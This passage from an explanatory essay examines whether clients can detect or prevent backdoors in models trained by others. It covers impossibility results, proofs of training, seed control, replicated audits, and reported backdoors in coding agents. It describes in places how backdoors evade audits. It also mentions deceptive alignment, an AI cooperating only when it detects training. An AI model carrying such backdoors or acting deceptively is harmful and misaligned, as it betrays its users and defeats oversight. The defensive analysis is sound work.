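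The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples, whatever their distribution. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender doesn't need to learn the function and only has to check how many yes-or-no tests the tree applies before it reaches an answer.

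Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. A random input reaches one at depth 30 or more with probability at most $1000/2^{30}$, about one in a million. If both $f$ and $f^*$ reached an answer on $x^*$ within 30 questions, they would differ on every input that gives the same answers to those questions, or at least a $2^{-60}$ fraction of all inputs. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs must therefore use an unusually deep endpoint in one of the trees. Since $f$ almost never reaches such an endpoint on a random trigger, reaching one is evidence that the tree is $f^*$.

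Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. An obvious extension to logical formulas would look for gates that receive unusual combinations of bits, but Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats it. His formula differs from one without a backdoor on only a single input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination of bits at least an eighth of the time. Simplifying the formula first would expose the backdoor, but obfuscation is meant to prevent such simplification.

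### Where recognition fails

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size. Their attacker starts with a function that returns pseudorandom bits determined by a key $K$, and obfuscates it to get $f$. To get $f^*$, the attacker punctures the key at $x^*$, hard-codes the opposite of the correct bit for that input, and obfuscates the result. The two functions differ only at $x^*$, one of the $2^n$ inputs.

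If the attacker stores the correct bit instead, the punctured program computes exactly the same function as the original, so iO hides the change. Flipping the stored bit is also impossible to notice, because the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The trigger also looks like a random input, since both are drawn at random from the same distribution. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

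The impossibility result is a limited threat to the bank. The correct answers in the proof have no pattern that an efficient algorithm could learn, whereas a loan classifier exists because somebody learned a pattern from examples. A client who can learn that pattern again can compare the new model's answers with those of the delivered network, even if the delivered network is obfuscated. The result rules out a universal method that works from the delivered circuit alone. It remains open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn that class, so such a defence could not work by relearning the function.

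Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when they are missing. They point out that nobody selects the trigger at random in that case, so defences that depend on random selection may not carry over. They are also wary of defences based on relearning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive behaviour. However, developers would have records of the whole training process, which could help a great deal. In the iO construction, for example, a defender who had the original key $K$ could compute the correct bit for any input and recognise the trigger immediately.

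## Whether a client can trust a model trained by someone else

A client that cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model can check how the trainer made it. Checking is easier when the client buys only computing power and chooses the data, the program and all the settings itself than when it also buys expertise and lets the trainer make some of these choices.

### What a proof of training proves

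For a client who buys only computing power, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer deliver a proof of correct training along with the model. Training is a long series of steps. Let $s_t$ be the weights and other stored numbers after step $t$, $d_t$ the data for the next step, and $r_t$ its random numbers. Honest training satisfies

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,d_t,r_t)$$

at every step, where $f$ is the agreed update rule.

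The trainer first commits to all these numbers. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large set of numbers. The trainer cannot change the numbers afterwards, but can reveal some of them later and prove that they match the fingerprint. The trainer then proves that the equation holds at every step, and the client makes three checks:

1. The fingerprints of the data and the starting weights match those that the client computed from its own copies.
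2. The proof of each step is valid, and each step starts from the state in which the previous one ended.
3. The delivered weights match the last fingerprint.

Without the third check, a trainer could prove one training run and deliver a different model.

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of long sums, which many systems prove with a method called sumcheck. It reduces checking a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). For example, let $g(x,y)=3x+5y+2xy$, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and suppose the trainer claims that the four values of $g$ where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1 add up to 18.

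1. The trainer adds up over $y$ only and sends the result, $8x+5$. The client checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18.
2. The client picks a random number for $x$, such as 4, where the line has the value 37. The trainer sends $g(4,y)=12+13y$, and the client checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 12 and 25, add up to 37.
3. The client picks a random number for $y$, such as 7, and has the trainer open the commitment to show $g(4,7)$. It must equal $12+13\times7=103$, which is 2 modulo 101.

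A trainer who claims 19 must send a different line in the first round, and two different lines agree at most at one point. The client therefore catches the false claim with probability at least 99/101. Real systems use far larger numbers and need only about 40 rounds for a sum of a trillion terms.

### What the proofs cost

Proving that a model was trained correctly is much harder than proving that a finished model computed a single answer correctly. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step, and often uses random numbers.

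*VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduce the work by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large model and trains only a small addition to it. Kaizen (2024) proves full training, and Liang, Guo and colleagues quote the computing resources it needs in *zkLLMPoT* (2026). VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues include in their comparison, proves only that each training step limited the influence of any single example and added the noise that a privacy guarantee requires.

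| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | Each LoRA step | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs | Each LoRA step | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Each step of full training | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriDP | Privacy measures in each step | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |

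Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. At 249 seconds per proof, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 40 minutes to train and 29 days to prove on one processor. Memory is also a limit, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only by handling one layer at a time.

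Checking a proof of training is meant to be fast, but it isn't always. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that a laptop checks the final proof of a run in 0.18 seconds. But when Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA, checking took over a hundred times as long as the training step, and 14 to 31 percent as long as proving. At that speed, a bank with suitable hardware would do better to retrain the model. These proofs also hide the data and weights from whoever checks them, which the bank doesn't need because it owns both.

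A proof of LoRA training covers only the small set of weights added to the frozen model, so it is still valid if the frozen model already contains a backdoor. It is also valid if the training data is poisoned, since the trainer can prove correct training on whatever data the client approved.

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the model's test score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs. Proving the operations they measured took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The scheme stops a trainer from tuning the model to the test or misreporting the score. It doesn't protect against an undetectable backdoor, because a backdoored model scores as well as an honestly trained one.

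### When the trainer picks the random numbers

Even a complete proof of training does not rule out the random-features backdoor, in which the trainer tampers only with the random draws. The proof correctly shows that the delivered weights follow from the data and some set of random numbers, but the client also needs to know where those numbers came from. Random numbers can set the order of the training data as well as the starting weights, and Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker can in principle plant a backdoor merely by changing that order.

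Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. In the simplest, the client supplies the randomness. The bank picks a random 256-bit seed, and an agreed pseudorandom generator expands it into every random number that training needs. The proof must cover this expansion too. The bank should also choose the generator, because a trainer who designed it could build in a backdoor, as in Dual EC DRBG.

The agreed generator largely prevents the backdoor, even if the trainer picks the seed. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, an honest weight vector fitted the backdoor key about one time in five. The chance that all 1,200 vectors fit a given key is $0.2^{1200}$, or about $10^{-839}$. There are only about $10^{77}$ possible 256-bit seeds, so almost certainly none of them produces weights that fit the key. But a trainer who picks the seed can still train a thousand models and deliver the one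 that happens to treat certain applicants best, which the bank can prevent by supplying the seed.

If the trainer contributes any of the data, the bank should reveal the seed only after the trainer has committed to that data, because a trainer who knows the seed could tailor the data to it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) also uses unpredictable seeds. A trainer who had prepared a model in advance would have to train it again with the new seed.

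The second remedy is for the trainer to prove that the sampling was honest. Since tampered weights pass every efficient test, the proof has to cover how the weights were produced. For example, the trainer could commit to a secret key, wait for a public random value such as a lottery result, and compute the seed from the two. The trainer could then give a zero-knowledge proof that it used the committed key, without revealing the key. This is useful if the trainer has a reason to keep the seed secret, but it adds work and still needs a source of randomness that the trainer does not control.

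Joint coin-flipping is better when a third party also has to trust the result, such as a regulator who might suspect that the bank and the trainer picked a convenient seed together. In the basic two-party version, the trainer commits to a random string $a$, the other party announces a random string $b$, and the trainer reveals $a$. The seed is $a\oplus b$. If $a$ is 10110010 and $b$ is 01101100, the seed is 11011110. The seed is random if at least one party chose randomly. Without the commitment, whoever announced their string last could choose the seed.

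A trainer who dislikes the seed can still refuse to reveal $a$ and blame a technical fault. Starting again would give the trainer a second chance at a convenient seed, so the other parties should treat a refusal as a failure to fulfil the contract. The version that Goldwasser and colleagues mention uses several servers and assumes that at least one is honest. The regulator could run one of them.

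### Retraining from recorded seeds

Once the bank has fixed the seed, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer give an auditor a transcript containing the data, the code, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor then repeats the training for a few of these intervals and checks that each run ends close to the next saved weights.

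The results are close but not identical because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Different processors add up long sums in different orders, so honest runs diverge. The auditor has to allow for some difference, and a trainer may be able to hide changes within it.

An auditor checking random features can allow only tiny differences in the weights. In the example with 10,000 coordinates and a key of length 20, the trainer moves each weight vector by at most 0.025, or 0.025 percent of its length, so an auditor who ignored differences of 0.1 percent would accept the backdoored weights. Training does not change this layer, so the auditor can generate it from the seed and require an almost exact match.

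Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measure how much honest training runs differ across ten kinds of processors and use the result as the limit on acceptable differences. They compare gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, because some training methods shrink large gradients, which hides differences in the weights. The trainer saves evidence only at the ends of intervals of up to 2,000 steps and commits to all of it before learning which intervals the auditors will repeat. In their tests, the method added 14.3 percent to the computation and caught every attack they tried. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals. They claim to catch only deviations that change the gradients by more than the limit.

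In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights, the data and the stored training state at every step, and repeat 1 percent of the steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. The method caught almost all changes to the data that were large enough for a poisoning attack.

Random checks work well for finding changes that affect many steps. If the auditor repeats 1 percent of the steps, the probability of missing all $k$ false steps is $0.99^k$, which is 0.7 percent for 500 false steps but 99 percent for one. Liu and Sharma spread their data attacks evenly over the run, but a trainer who adds a finished signature check to the weights needs only one false step. Choi and colleagues also look for unusually large changes between saved weights, and the auditor should repeat any step with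 such a change.

Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the trainer loses if caught cheating, and assume that the trainer weighs gains against losses. Suppose auditors repeat a tenth of the training steps, and a backdoor planted in one step is worth 1 million dollars to the trainer. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the deposit exceeds 9 million dollars. The bank would struggle to set the right deposit because it does not know what a backdoor is worth to the trainer.

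In Liu and Sharma's system, an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine signs the records. They assume that the trainer cannot alter or copy this program, but it uses the practical kind of obfuscation, which has no security proof. They mention a cryptographic alternative but use the obfuscated program because it is faster.

In Jia and colleagues' method, the client splits the training into short runs, sends some of them to several cloud providers, and compares the models they return. The client does not need an auditor with its own processors. When half of the providers were malicious and each planted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6 percent of them. The method assumes that the providers do not collude.

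The method found backdoors best when it compared how the models behave. Jia and colleagues justify this by arguing that every backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour. The signature backdoor is a counterexample, because no one without the signing key can find an answer that it changes. A client worried about such a backdoor should also compare the weights. Su and colleagues report that an attacker who knew the method could evade it in at least one of their settings.

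All these methods depend on a trustworthy starting point. Choi and colleagues point out that a trainer could fake a transcript by declaring the finished weights to be the random starting weights. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to prevent this, so the client has to fix the seed here too. Retraining may also miss a small amount of poisoned data, since Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check will almost certainly overlook a data set that differs in only a few examples.

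### When the trainer supplies the expertise

The 2022 definition requires an agreed training procedure as its baseline, and no such procedure exists if the trainer chooses the architecture, data and algorithm. A proof that the trainer followed their own secret algorithm would not rule out a backdoor, because the algorithm itself could plant one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it as an open problem.

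Before signing the contract, the bank can still insist on a standard architecture. This excludes the lattice verifier, which has a layer of sines, and the implementation by Ngo and colleagues, which delivers the signature verifier as a separate block. The bank can also refuse any network with a large layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, which rules out the random-features backdoors and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues.

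A trainer can hide logic among the ordinary weights of a standard architecture. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs changes to fewer than ten neurons. So few neurons can recognise a simple trigger, but a signature check may need a million gates. A fixed architecture of modest size is therefore a greater obstacle to a cryptographic backdoor than to an ordinary one.

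The bank can demand unobfuscated weights. This rules out the constructions of Kalavasis and colleagues and exposes the plain signature check, but it does not help against backdoors in random features.

Training records are more useful if the bank uses them to have the model retrained. It could buy the recipe from one company and pay another to run it with a seed the bank chooses. The second company's model would contain nothing that the first had planted in its own weights or random draws. It could still be affected by anything harmful in the recipe, such as poisoned data, wrong labels or hidden instructions in the code, but people can inspect these before the run. The bank would pay for training twice, and the first company would have to reveal the expertise it sells. A company that refuses could let an independent reviewer read the recipe in confidence.

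The bank could also buy models from several independent suppliers and approve a loan only if most of them approve it. The other models will probably reject an altered application that triggers one supplier's backdoor. This works against every construction that changes a decision, detectable or not, as long as the suppliers do not collude. But if the suppliers all started from the same public model, their models may have inherited the same backdoor. Ordinary adversarial examples that fool several networks also remain a problem.

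Finally, the bank can limit what the model decides alone. It might require an employee to approve every loan above a certain amount and review a random 5 percent of the rest. If the trainer sold 100 approvals for loans below that amount, the chance that none was reviewed would be about 0.6 percent. But the reviewer might mistake a backdoored approval for an ordinary error. To check, the bank could round the amounts in the application and run the model again. Rounding removes a signature hidden in the last digits, so the model may then reject the loan.

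| Demand | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard architecture without fixed random layers | Separate signature verifiers, tampered random features, the near-equal outputs of Bogdanov and colleagues | Logic hidden in ordinary weights, strengthened class directions |
| Weights without obfuscation | Both constructions by Kalavasis and colleagues | Tampered random features and other backdoors in ordinary-looking weights |
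| Training records, with a second company repeating the run | Everything planted in the first company's weights or random draws | Poisoned data and code, dishonesty by the second company |
| Several independent suppliers | Backdoors that only one supplier can trigger | Collusion, shared components, adversarial examples that fool several models |
| Limits on what the model decides alone | No construction | Every backdoor, but with less damage |

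### How likely is a cryptographic backdoor?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. One objection is that attackers don't need cryptography while much simpler methods work. A backdoor only has to pass the tests that clients actually run, and few clients examine the weights.

Recent demonstrations support the objection. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. In tests described in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, researchers paired a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in an agent's training data. An attacker could add such examples to a public dataset that developers trust.

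In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security researcher trained models to repair faulty code correctly but add an extra line whenever the code belonged to the Linux kernel. The models recognised the kernel from file names and coding style, so an auditor had no secret password to find. The researcher described making such a model as "very simple".

A simple backdoor can be hard to remove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which backdoors remained after several kinds of safety training.

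Microsoft's neuron-editing method, Lazarus, requires no training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers reprogrammed neurons that rarely activate. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. The method requires access to the stored weights, which a dishonest trainer has. Microsoft had not seen attackers use it.

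We can infer little from that about how often backdoors occur. Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful acts of sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to report the others. The problem is worse for cryptographic backdoors. Ngo and colleagues and Collins and colleagues built theirs as research demonstrations, but a malicious one might be discovered only if someone leaked the key or noticed how it was being used.

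The objection is probably right about what a typical attacker would do today, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the theorems, because simple backdoors are becoming easier to find. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious changes to a model's weights when asked to look. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, unlike honest fine-tuning, which changes weights broadly. If such audits become routine, attackers will have more reason to use provably undetectable backdoors.

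The researchers quoted by Pogorelec add that reliably detecting a backdoor requires comparing the model's weights with the original ones. A bank can obtain the original weights if its trainer fine-tuned a public model. If the trainer trained the model from scratch, no original exists, and the bank has to pay for a second training run to create one.

A trainer with many clients and a reputation to lose has the most to gain from a cryptographic backdoor. If one client discovers a simple backdoor, all the others will start looking for it, and anyone who learns the trigger can use it. A signature backdoor keeps outsiders from using it even after someone discovers it. Cryptography offers little benefit to a criminal who needs a coding agent to run one malicious command.
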